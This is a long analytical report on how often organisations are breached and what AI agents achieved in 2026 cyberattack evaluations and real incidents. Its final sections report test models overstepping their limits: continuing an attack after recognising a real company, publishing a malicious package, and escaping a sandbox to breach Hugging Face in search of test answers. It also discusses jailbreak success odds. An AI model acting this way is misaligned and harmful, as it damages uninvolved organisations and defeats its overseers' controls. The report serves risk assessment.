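The last row counts each flaw on each machine separately. According to *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), these numbers come from the security company Qualys, which contributed over a billion records. Abbasi reports that the median time from detecting a flaw on a machine to closing it held steady at 9 days. That is compatible with 43 days for the whole organisation, because a few forgotten machines can stay vulnerable long after the rest are fixed.

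From these figures, an ordinary organisation has roughly 1.9 flaws open at any moment, up from just under one the year before. This assumes that 16 flaws a year each stay open somewhere in the organisation for 43 days (16 × 43 ÷ 365). The true number is probably higher, since the 43 days cover only flaws that organisations eventually fixed everywhere. But not every open flaw is a way in from the internet, because the figures combine machines that outsiders can reach with machines they can't, such as an accountant's laptop behind a firewall.

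Organisations closed more cases in 2025 than in any earlier year, so the delays do not seem to come from defenders working less. But the number of cases they faced had grown from 69 million in 2022 to 527 million. In every year, 60 to 70 percent were still open after a week. Verizon suggests that this may be close to the limit for any process in which people have to approve each repair. Abbasi concludes that adding staff or more of the current tools will not close the gap, and that companies need automated repair. Qualys sells products for managing such repairs, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but carelessness alone does not easily explain the slow first week.

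A minority of organisations do much better than the rest, which is some evidence that weaknesses are clustered in certain ones. This minority fixes a flaw when it judges that attackers are likely to use it, without waiting for CISA to list it. Defenders closed 64 million cases this way in 2025, 30 percent more than in 2024, but these cases fell from 17 to 12 percent of the total.

Attackers also have many old flaws to choose from. Of the 1,526 flaws on CISA's list in February 2026, 991 showed signs of attack in the previous twelve months. Attackers used nearly half of those 991 almost every day, and four-fifths of the flaws used that often dated from before 2024. A moderately skilled attacker can therefore achieve a lot with published tools, provided the target has neglected updates for a couple of years.

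By mid-November 2026, public databases had recorded more than 100,000 new flaws for the year, over twice the total for 2025, the technology site Clubic reported. VulnCheck, a company that tracks flaws, attributes most of the increase to AI. Some programmes that receive reports of flaws, including one for the data transfer tool cURL, have closed because they could not keep up, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*.

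VulnCheck found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 percent. If that share holds for 2026's doubled total, attackers will exploit about 1,400 of that year's flaws, compared with fewer than 700 from 2025. Defenders can still ignore most new flaws if they can tell which ones matter. The share may be low because attackers have limited labour. Verizon points out that they have to write exploits and maintain the machines that search for targets, and can do this for only so many flaws at once. Its analysts acknowledge that automation could change that.

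### Breaches that nobody counts

A percentage in a breach report is a share of known breaches, not an organisation's chance of suffering one. In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue gives the example of ransomware, which featured in 48 percent of the breaches. This doesn't mean that an organisation has a 48 percent chance of being hit by it. A breach enters the collection only if the attack succeeded, somebody noticed it, the case met Verizon's criteria, and one of the contributors had access to it. The 22,000 breaches can't be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many organisations the contributors would have heard about if those organisations had been breached.

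Even Verizon's analysts sometimes infer too much from a method's share of breaches. Anthropic gave them data on 793 people or groups it had acted against for malicious use of its models between March 2025 and February 2026. Phishing accounted for 44 percent of the methods of entry that these attackers sought AI's help with. Since phishing's share of breaches had barely changed for years, the analysts suggested that AI might not be making it more successful against organisations. But if AI had helped phishing and other methods equally, every share would have stayed the same while the number of breaches rose.

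In the same data, the median attacker sought help with about 15 known techniques, and fewer than 2.5 percent of the observations involved techniques with at most one known tool. Anthropic put less than 1 percent of the attackers in its two highest risk categories. So up to February 2026, most of them were using AI for ordinary methods, which would be enough to breach organisations vulnerable to those methods.

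Many breaches never become known even to the victim. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and an intruder who plans to sell access has good reason to disturb nothing. Ransomware victims learn of the attack when they receive the ransom demand, so breach collections contain too much ransomware and too little quiet spying. Organisations with few logs may never discover an intruder, and others do so only long afterwards. The Russian testers found earlier intrusions in about a fifth of their 2023 projects, which suggests that such cases are common.

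Victims who do notice a breach often don't report it. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), by the British ministries DSIT and the Home Office, found that only 40 percent of businesses that had identified a breach or attack reported the most disruptive one to anyone outside the business. Its estimates imply that about 9,000 British businesses suffered a ransomware crime in a year, while the Cyentia Institute's collection gains about 12,000 significant incidents of every kind a year worldwide. The British estimate is based on only about 15 businesses in the survey, so it could easily be wrong by half, but even then public records must be missing most cases.

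### How often organisations are breached

Survey organisers and insurers can calculate rates because they know how many organisations they asked or insured. The British survey questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025 about the previous twelve months. In its best-known result, 43 percent had experienced a breach or attack. Phishing was reported by 38 percent of all businesses, which could mean only that staff had received fraudulent emails. The 43 percent is therefore mostly a measure of attempts rather than successful breaches.

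The survey also contains better figures. Three percent of businesses had suffered a cyber crime other than phishing, such as hacking, ransomware or malware that got through their defences. This includes crimes that began with a phishing email. One percent reported that outsiders had gained unauthorised access to files or networks. The median cost of a crime other than phishing was £250, which means few of these incidents can have come close to a full takeover.

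The insurer Coalition reports that its customers' claim rate rose 3 percent in 2025. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) puts the rate at 1.54 claims a year for every 100 policyholders, based on more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries. Some claims involved no breach, such as those where a criminal tricked an employee into sending money without accessing any system. Counting only ransomware, hijacked mailboxes and payment frauds that began with a hijacked mailbox gives about 1 claim a year for every 100 policyholders. Another fifth of all claims were of other kinds, and some of those were presumably breaches too.

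The Cyentia Institute's figure is much higher. Using a model, the institute estimates that a typical organisation has a 9.3 percent chance of at least one significant incident a year, up from 2.5 percent in 2008. These incidents include accidental leaks and system failures. More importantly, the estimate is based only on organisations in the institute's database, all of which have had at least one recorded incident. The institute describes the result as an upper bound.

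| Source | Who is in the denominator | What counts | Yearly rate | Larger organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT and Home Office | British businesses | Any breach or attack, including phishing emails | 43% | 69% |
| DSIT and Home Office | British businesses | Cyber crime other than phishing | 3% | 6% |
| DSIT and Home Office | British businesses | Outsiders accessing files or networks | 1% | 3% |
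| Risk & Insurance | Coalition's policyholders | Any claim | 1.54% | 5.72% |
| Risk & Insurance | Coalition's policyholders | Ransomware claims | 0.32% | Not given |
| Cyentia Institute | Organisations with a recorded incident | Any significant incident, including accidents | 9.3% | Higher |

"Larger" means the survey's large businesses and policyholders with more than $100 million in revenue. The results are fairly close when the definitions are similar. The survey's 9,000 ransomware victims are about 0.6 percent of British businesses, roughly twice the insurer's rate. Insurers often require customers to take certain precautions, which might explain some of the difference. It seems that in an ordinary year a few percent of organisations know that somebody broke in, and considerably fewer suffer an attack that stops them from working.

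All three sources show that larger organisations are breached more often, but how much more often depends almost entirely on how the rate is calculated. By the Cyentia Institute's figures, companies with revenue above $100 billion had about 1,170 times as many incidents per firm as those below $10 million, when all firms of each size are included. When the institute counted only organisations in its database, the largest were less than six times as likely as the smallest to have an incident in a given year. Part of the gap arises because the first measure counts every incident, and a giant company can have dozens in a year, while the second counts only whether a company had any. Most of the rest probably comes from the second measure leaving out the millions of small firms with no recorded incident. Claims Journal (2020) reported that an older edition of the study put the yearly chance of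 a breach at about half for the 250 largest American firms and 2 percent for small and mid-sized ones.

Claims data also bear on whether criminals are turning to smaller victims. Chubb's *2026 EMEA Cyber Claims Report* (2026) says that small and medium-sized companies in Europe and Britain claimed much more often, while claims from mid-size and large businesses were less frequent than at any time in five years. This is what the third view predicts, but the British survey fits it only in part. The share of large businesses reporting crimes other than phishing fell from 15 to 6 percent in a year, although 6 percent of the 155 large businesses in the sample is about nine companies. But the share of businesses with fewer than ten employees that reported ransomware attacks also fell, from 3 to 1 percent over two years. If criminals have moved towards smaller companies, they had not yet reached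 the very smallest in large numbers by the end of 2025.

### One breach rate, opposite explanations

A low yearly breach rate can mean good defences or few attempts, and these figures make it possible to work out how few. Suppose that serious attempts on an organisation arrive at random, at an average of λ a year, and that each succeeds with probability *s*. Successful attempts then arrive at an average of λ*s* a year, and the chance of at least one in a year is

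1 − e^(−λ*s*)

This formula replaces the fixed number of attempts in the earlier formula with an average, which suits organisations that may go years without a serious attempt. The breach rate depends only on the product of λ and *s*.

For a 3 percent rate, λ*s* must be about 0.0305. The organisation then faces one serious attempt about every 30 years if 90 percent of attempts succeed (*s* = 0.9), or about every 20 months if 5 percent do.

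| Yearly breach rate | Time between attempts if 90% succeed | If 20% succeed | If 5% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 years | 20 years | 5 years |
| 3% | 30 years | 7 years | 20 months |
| 9.3% | 9 years | 2 years | 6 months |

Breach rates alone therefore cannot show which view is right. But given those rates, each view implies a particular number of attempts, which it might be possible to check.

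The Russian penetration testers judged that a low-skilled attacker could get into 63 percent of large companies. About 6 percent of large British businesses suffered a cyber crime other than phishing in a year. If the testers' figure applied to those businesses, each would face a serious attempt only about once a decade. That seems low for companies that attackers probe every day, though most of that probing may not be serious.

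The success rate of attacks depends on what counts as an attempt. One large company told the British survey that it blocked over 1,000 phishing attempts a week. If all of these counted, and the company had the 6 percent rate of large businesses generally, about one attempt in 840,000 would succeed. Few of those emails can have been serious attempts, and no public source counts how many serious attempts organisations face.

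The share of breaches that organisations discover is also unknown. If it is *d*, the recorded rate is 1 − e^(−λ*sd*). A recorded rate of 3 percent then corresponds to a true rate of about 6 percent if organisations discover half of their breaches, and about 26 percent if they discover one in ten. So λ, *s* or both could be much higher than the table suggests.

A surge in attempts would not reveal the success rate, *s*, unless somebody counted the attempts. If attempts rose tenfold and nothing else changed, a 3 percent breach rate would rise to 26 percent whether *s* was 90 percent or 5 percent, because the starting number of attempts would have been low in the first case and high in the second.

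A surge in attempts could also show whether the weakness is widespread or confined to a few organisations. Suppose attempts always succeed against one organisation in 20 and always fail against the rest. The average success rate is still 5 percent, and with an average of slightly less than one attempt a year on each organisation, the breach rate is again 3 percent. But a tenfold rise in attempts would raise the breach rate only to 5 percent, because attackers would keep breaching the same organisations.

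### When automation tried everyone

The number of attempts is sometimes clearer because a program attacked nearly everything it could reach. The WannaCry worm did this in May 2017. It used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had released a fix for two months earlier, encrypted the files on each machine and demanded a ransom. Britain's National Audit Office later found that the worm had infected 34 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England, or 14 percent, and that another 46 were disrupted but not infected.

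WannaCry got into 14 percent of trusts, which is a low estimate of how many had an opening. A security researcher halted the worm within hours, so it may never have reached some trusts, and it tried only one method. An attacker with five methods, each as effective as WannaCry, would have got into 54 percent of trusts if the methods worked independently, and fewer if trusts open to one method tended to be open to the others.

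CL0P's 2023 campaign against MOVEit, a file-transfer product, was more profitable. The gang had a zero-day, which puts the operation beyond the moderately skilled attacker in the claim. With it, CL0P could attack exposed MOVEit servers over a few days and copy their files. The security company Emsisoft eventually counted more than 2,700 affected organisations, many of which had never installed MOVEit. The BBC and British Airways, for example, lost staff data because their payroll supplier, Zellis, used it.

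The data in MOVEit were valuable enough that CL0P didn't need to go further into most victims' networks. Firms were unaffected if neither they nor their suppliers used MOVEit, even if they had weak passwords or old servers.

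## What AI agents achieve in controlled tests

The WannaCry worm and CL0P's MOVEit campaign each relied on a single flaw, but to match a moderately skilled attacker, an AI agent has to find its own way through an unfamiliar network. Controlled tests are a good way to check whether it can, because researchers know what is on the network, see failures as well as successes, and can repeat the same attack.

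### A simulated takeover in 32 steps

AISI's 32-step range, The Last Ones, imitates a small corporate network of about 20 machines in four parts, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The agent starts with access to the network, so the range tests what an attacker can do after breaking in. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimates that a human expert would need 14 hours, while AISI gives 20 in later posts. Either way, an expert could finish in two or three working days, so the task should fit easily into the several weeks that RAND gives its tier 2 attacker.

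The token budget in the table limits how much text an agent can process in one attempt, so it is a rough measure of the computing power used.

| Model | Token budget | Average steps completed | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, tested by April 2026 | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
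| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | Up to 100 million | Not given | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | Up to 100 million | Not given | 3 of 10 |

GPT-4o and Opus 4.6 each had a budget of 10 million tokens, so the rise from 1.7 steps to 9.8 came from better models. Larger budgets also helped, and using them required no technical skill from the person running the agent. Each tenfold increase in budget added about the same number of steps. For Opus 4.6, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens added about six steps.

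If that pattern had continued, Opus 4.6 would have needed nearly 400 times as many tokens to complete all 32 steps. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85, so one takeover would have cost about $32,000, over three times the tier 2 budget. Two months later, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps within 100 million tokens. An attacker with little money would have gained far more by waiting for the next model than by spending more on Opus 4.6.

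Step counts make agents look closer to success than they were, because the later steps take longer. Before Mythos, the best single run reached step 22 of 32, which covers only about 6 of the 14 hours an expert would need. The last ten steps take the other 8 hours, or about three times as long per step. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps also overstates how far its unsuccessful runs got. If three of its ten runs completed all 32 steps, the other seven stopped at about step 18 on average.

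Ten runs are also too few to measure success rates precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of 7 to 65 percent, and six in ten with a rate of 26 to 88 percent. The newer version of Mythos Preview may therefore have done better on The Last Ones partly by luck. Its results on Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, are better evidence that it had improved. The best models up to February had averaged fewer than one and a half steps on that test. In April the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview could not finish it either, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. In May the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

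### Agents compared with professionals

AISI also gives models short, self-contained tasks, such as finding the weakness in an unfamiliar program. It grades them by the experience a person would need, which is one to three years for an apprentice task, three to ten for a practitioner task and at least ten for an expert task. RAND's tier 2 attacker is presumably at about practitioner level. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 percent of the time. That figure probably comes from few tasks, since only eight of the 70 that AISI uses for comparisons over time are at expert level.

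AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete 80 percent of the time on a small budget of 2.5 million tokens, where length is the time an expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5's result was 16 minutes. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, each of which AISI estimates would take an expert 8 to 12 hours. The suite has too few long tasks to measure how much further the newest models can go. The human times are also uncertain, since AISI timed people on only about a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

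The most direct comparison with people comes from a 2025 Stanford-led study by Lin and colleagues, in which ten professional penetration testers and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. The team's own agent, ARTEMIS, found nine valid weaknesses and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. About 82 percent of its reports were correct, which implies that two of its eleven were false alarms. One version of ARTEMIS was the $18-an-hour agent in the earlier cost comparison. Existing agents did worse than most of the professionals, so the results depended a good deal on the program that organised the model's work.

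The researchers scored participants on the weaknesses they found and confirmed, so ARTEMIS's second place doesn't mean that it took over the university's network. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have interrupted. In a real attack, they might have cut off the agent or any of the ten professionals. The study is good evidence that an agent can match professionals at finding weaknesses in a large, untidy network, but it provides very little evidence of how long either would have lasted against defenders trying to stop them.

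In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025), Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito let language models attack a practice network built on Active Directory, the Windows system that manages accounts and permissions in most large organisations. The attack started inside the network, as if someone had already broken in, and the agent could take over accounts without human help.

Newer models can also find flaws that nobody has published. Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of AI models, compared two OpenAI models in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Irregular's FrontierCyber tests measure whether a model can find zero-days in real software and hardware.

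| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | None solved | None solved |
| CyScenarioBench, longer attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |

Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so either the samples are small or the ratings don't reflect how difficult the challenges are for models. The improvement is still large at every level below elite. These results are strong evidence that automated attackers can handle zero-days.

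On technical skill alone, the best AI agents had probably matched a moderately skilled attacker by spring 2026, and the leading models that autumn were well past that level in some respects. However, The Last Ones contained weaknesses that its builders had planted for the agent to find.

### A network with no planted way in

AISI built its hardest range, Zero Energy, to remove that advantage. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the aim was to test whether a model could find and exploit a route that nobody had planted, in a network whose design security experts had reviewed. The range imitates a company that does commercially sensitive research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the corporate, management and research systems each had a separate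 Active Directory structure. Administrators had a dedicated workstation, internal traffic was signed or encrypted, and endpoint protection was running. The range was much better defended than the networks where CISA's teams keep finding shared passwords and little internal separation.

AISI told the agent to gain administrator control of the Windows systems in the research part, but not how to do it. The agent started without a working login there. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, although Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that more time or a larger budget might have helped it.

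| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two Astra models' methods may matter more than their speed. According to AISI's technical report, as Zorz quotes it, the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them", and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. The models could therefore keep going when no existing tool worked, a situation that would stop an attacker who can only run other people's tools.

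In its system card of 17 November, OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and the cheaper Sol, as Critical for cybersecurity. Previously, only GPT-6 Astra had that rating. According to Thesis9, AISI thinks its results support the rating for the two Astra models because they devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

Some news coverage contrasted the five months it took to build Zero Energy with the five hours the fastest attack took. Thesis9 points out that this compares building a network with breaking into it. The contrast therefore doesn't show how long a human attacker would need. AISI also hasn't been able to say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

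A misconfigured router in the range made the attack easier. AISI had meant the agents to begin outside the protected systems and break into an exposed machine first, but the router let them reach internal services directly. Although the agents still had no login, AISI says they effectively started from assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold. Like The Last Ones, Zero Energy therefore doesn't show that a model can get in from the internet.

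Other features of the range helped the attacker too. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that shields stored login secrets, because they didn't work well on simulated machines. The systems also lacked updates from September onwards, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The missing updates matter less than they might seem to, because being over two months behind is not unusual given the repair times that Verizon found.

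In other ways an ordinary company would be easier to attack than Zero Energy, which had no employees to deceive and no forgotten servers. The agents also had no internet access, so they could not look up or download anything published about the software they were attacking, whereas a criminal's agent could. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI had tightened its controls on internet access after agents in an earlier test took action against real people.

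It's therefore hard to say whether Zero Energy was easier or harder to take over than a typical mid-sized company. It was almost certainly better designed. But it was also small and had no cloud systems, which most companies now use for email, files and logins, so an agent that can take it over might still get lost in a larger, messier network.

### From one range to most organisations

GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy in all 12 runs, which is strong evidence that it can do so reliably. At the 95 percent confidence level, its true success rate on that network is at least 74 percent. But estimating what share of organisations a model could take over requires tests on many different networks, and these runs covered only one. Success on Zero Energy may not carry over to other environments, since GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy but in 59 percent of attempts at Irregular's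 longer attack scenarios.

The missing break-in weakens the inference further. Positive Technologies judged that a low-skilled attacker could have gained a foothold at 63 percent of its large clients in 2023. If an agent could do the same, and then took full control as often as Mythos Preview did on The Last Ones in April (30 percent of the time), it would take over about 19 percent of these companies. An agent that always succeeded once inside would take over 63 percent. Both figures assume that nobody intervenes and that companies which are easy to enter are no easier to take over than the rest. The claim that most organisations can be breached is better supported if "breached" is meant broadly, because a foothold may then be enough.

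AISI plans to test the two stages separately. According to Thesis9, the next version of Zero Energy will have one starting point outside the network and another where the attacker already has a foothold inside it.

Some of the newer tests did include defensive software. Zero Energy ran automated endpoint protection throughout, but this software did not stop either Astra model in any completed run. No person or AI software acted on its alerts, so the test showed only whether endpoint protection could block the attacks by itself.

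AISI also tested two slightly older or less capable models on better-protected networks, which had basic defences such as real-time antivirus (Data Governance Signal, *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*). AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with one that Anthropic released in June. Martin (2026) reports the results in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

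| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life, a small corporate network | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| A harder version of Doing Life | One success | Came close, no success |
| Zero Energy | No success | No success |

Mythos 5 succeeded on Doing Life a third as often as the earlier Mythos Preview had on The Last Ones in May. Antivirus may explain some of the gap, but the networks differ in other ways, and with ten runs on each, the gap could partly be chance. Running the same model on the same network with one protection switched on at a time would show how much each one helps. That would be more useful to a small company than another result on a harder range.

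Irregular's shorter challenges include attacking networks, finding flaws and evading detection. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once. That is a generous standard for evasion, because defenders who catch an intruder's first attempt will usually be watching for a second.

The tests may also understate what these agents can do. AISI calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better program around the model, a larger budget or a person steering it could all improve them. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. A competent criminal who steps in whenever an agent gets stuck will probably do better than the agent alone, though this matters more for the wider danger than for the claim about what automated attackers can do by themselves.

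### Who can use such an agent

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for its Zero Energy tests. OpenAI's customers get a model that is trained to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks and is also monitored. OpenAI tested these refusals with a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around them. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

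If each jailbreak has an 8.5 percent chance of working, someone who tries ten independent ones has a 59 percent chance that at least one will work. Real attempts are not independent, and a person who keeps trying may attract attention. OpenAI also refuses more requests from users it considers high-risk. An intrusion requires a long series of replies, so a jailbreak helps an attacker only if it keeps working or the attacker has others to replace it. These protections should stop many criminals, but we can't estimate how many from the refusal rate.

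OpenAI also offers approved security workers a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 through a programme called Daybreak. Defenders need this access because testing a network for weaknesses requires much the same skills as attacking it. But an attacker could try to steal or misuse an approved account instead of jailbreaking the ordinary model.

Criminals can also get capable models from other sources. In November the NCSC attributed much of the fall in attackers' costs to widely available attack frameworks, programs that organise an agent's work, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the frameworks were designed for authorised testing. Resellers sell access to commercial models through accounts that aren't the buyer's. This weakens safeguards that depend on knowing who the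 user is, though refusals built into the model still apply.

People can use open-weight models without account checks, and the developers can't monitor use, ban customers or withdraw a model after releasing it. The time open models take to catch up with the best commercial ones is therefore a rough measure of how long a new attacking skill stays behind safeguards. In July AISI estimated this lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The best open model it had tested, GLM-5.2, matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges.

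| Model | Cost of a 100-million-token range run |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | about $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | about $1.19 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro is cheap, but on The Last Ones it got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model for cyberattack even when it was released. An attacker could run a thousand attempts for little money, but if they all stalled halfway through the network, none would take it over. They might still produce many small breaches.

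Open models looked much weaker in a different comparison. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall in a British and American assessment, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October. The Next Web reported that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the new model's training, which cut its score on one hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Kimi K3 had scored 33 percent on that test, so the removal undid less than a fifth of the improvement.

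In December AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5. Anthropic restricts access to the Mythos models, but the Chinese model's weights became public in November, about five months after Mythos 5 was released, a gap that fits AISI's earlier estimate. Kimi refused none of AISI's tasks, and the testers did not need to jailbreak or modify it. Martin puts the cost of each successful attack at about $42. If failed runs cost the same and 3 in 10 succeed, a takeover of a network like Doing Life costs about $140 on average. A tier 2 attacker's $10,000 would pay for about 70 such takeovers if defenders didn't interfere.

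Kimi K3.1 Pro still could not complete Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026, so if open models stay four to seven months behind, an open model should match it between about March and June 2027. This estimate agrees with the NCSC's forecast for 2027, but assumes the lag will stay the same even after an unusually large jump by the leading models. Someone may also get similar results sooner by building a better program around a weaker model, as the difference between ARTEMIS and the other agents on the university network suggests.

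## What AI agents have done to real organisations

Even a perfect score on a test range does not establish how an agent would fare against a working organisation. In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations. Spies or criminals used some of these agents. Others got in by accident during tests that their developers had failed to isolate from the internet.

A case's value as evidence about the claim depends on the attacker's skill, the share of the work done by software, the strength of the victim's defences and the number of failed attempts. Published accounts are usually vaguest about the failed attempts.

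### Breaches that nobody ordered

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed the records of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In the tests, a model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs a model gained unauthorised access to real systems, which belonged to three organisations.

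One victim had the same name as the fictional company in the test. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and attacked that instead. It collected credentials for the real company's applications and infrastructure, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued the attack.

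Another victim was a security company. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry to infect the fictional company. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before the registry's security systems removed it. One was the security company's malware scanner, from which the model obtained credentials that it used to get further into the security company's infrastructure.

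In the remaining case, an unreleased research model couldn't reach its simulated target and scanned about 9,000 other targets. It broke into one company's internet-facing application and later stopped on its own after concluding that the target was real.

This doesn't amount to a success rate of 1 in 9,000. A tier 2 attacker might spend three weeks on each target. At that pace, one person would need about 520 years to cover 9,000 targets, so the model can only have checked most of them briefly. It also needed just one way in, so the count could have been one even if many of the other targets were equally weak. And a target in a scan is usually a machine or a web address, not an organisation.

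The scan does show that an attacker willing to attack anyone can find many targets when few machines are vulnerable. Even if only 1 internet-facing machine in 9,000 had a weakness that a quick check could find, there would be about 11,000 such machines in every 100 million.

A moderately skilled attacker could have used most of the techniques. Anthropic describes them as basic, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login, and says the models found no complex flaws. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic tried to contact the victims in late July and reached two of them, neither of which had noticed anything.

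The company that the model attacked because of its name is probably the closest example in the public record to a randomly chosen victim, since the model didn't pick it for being weak. But it is only one company, and Anthropic doesn't report how many other runs attacked a real system and failed. Dividing six by 141,006 wouldn't give a success rate either, because most of the runs presumably never tried anything outside the simulation.

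### Thirteen hours inside Hugging Face

Anthropic had started its review because of a more serious accident at OpenAI. While OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models in July, agents running on them exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get from their closed test environment onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold answers to the tests.

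OpenAI later reconstructed what the agents did at Hugging Face. On Friday 10 July, one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. The next day, agents uploaded datasets that they had built to make Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets and then run commands. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one server process to having administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of machines that run a company's services).

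By Monday 13 July the agents had run code on 41 of the company's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also taken credentials for its private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging system.

An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents carried out most of the intrusion. An agent running on the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also ran code on a production worker, but Hugging Face's access controls blocked its requests for wider information and secrets. Another agent altered a private repository and proposed a source code change, but the change never reached the live product.

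The agents breached Hugging Face and moved a long way through its systems, but nothing published shows that they controlled its whole network. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring system caught the intrusion by connecting several signals. The system uses a language model to separate important alerts from the daily noise. The disclosure, published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to earlier that week, so the agents apparently went undetected over the weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that this hadn't always happened before.

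The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials to contain the intrusion. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. Staff instead used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours when it would normally have taken days.

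OpenAI took longer to realise that its own agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a worried customer. Two days later an alert about other agents' activity led its staff to stored files containing Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI had also missed an earlier chance on 27 June, when a monitoring tool reported suspicious scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to a test of the same kind but advised that the run could continue.

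This attack was automated even by a strict definition, because no person chose the victim, approved any step or wanted the data. Five months earlier, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had reported that no general-purpose AI system was known to have carried out a real attack from start to finish.

However, the agents were more capable than the moderately skilled attacker in the claim. They found new flaws in Hugging Face's own software, and many of them worked in parallel and shared what they learned. Hugging Face was also an unusual victim. It probably had better monitoring than most companies its size, but its business requires it to process files from strangers, which is how the agents got in.

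The case partly supports the argument that long chains of steps reveal intruders. The agents took thousands of actions and eventually set off an alarm, but apparently only after they had copied private data and gained administrator access.

### Attempts that failed

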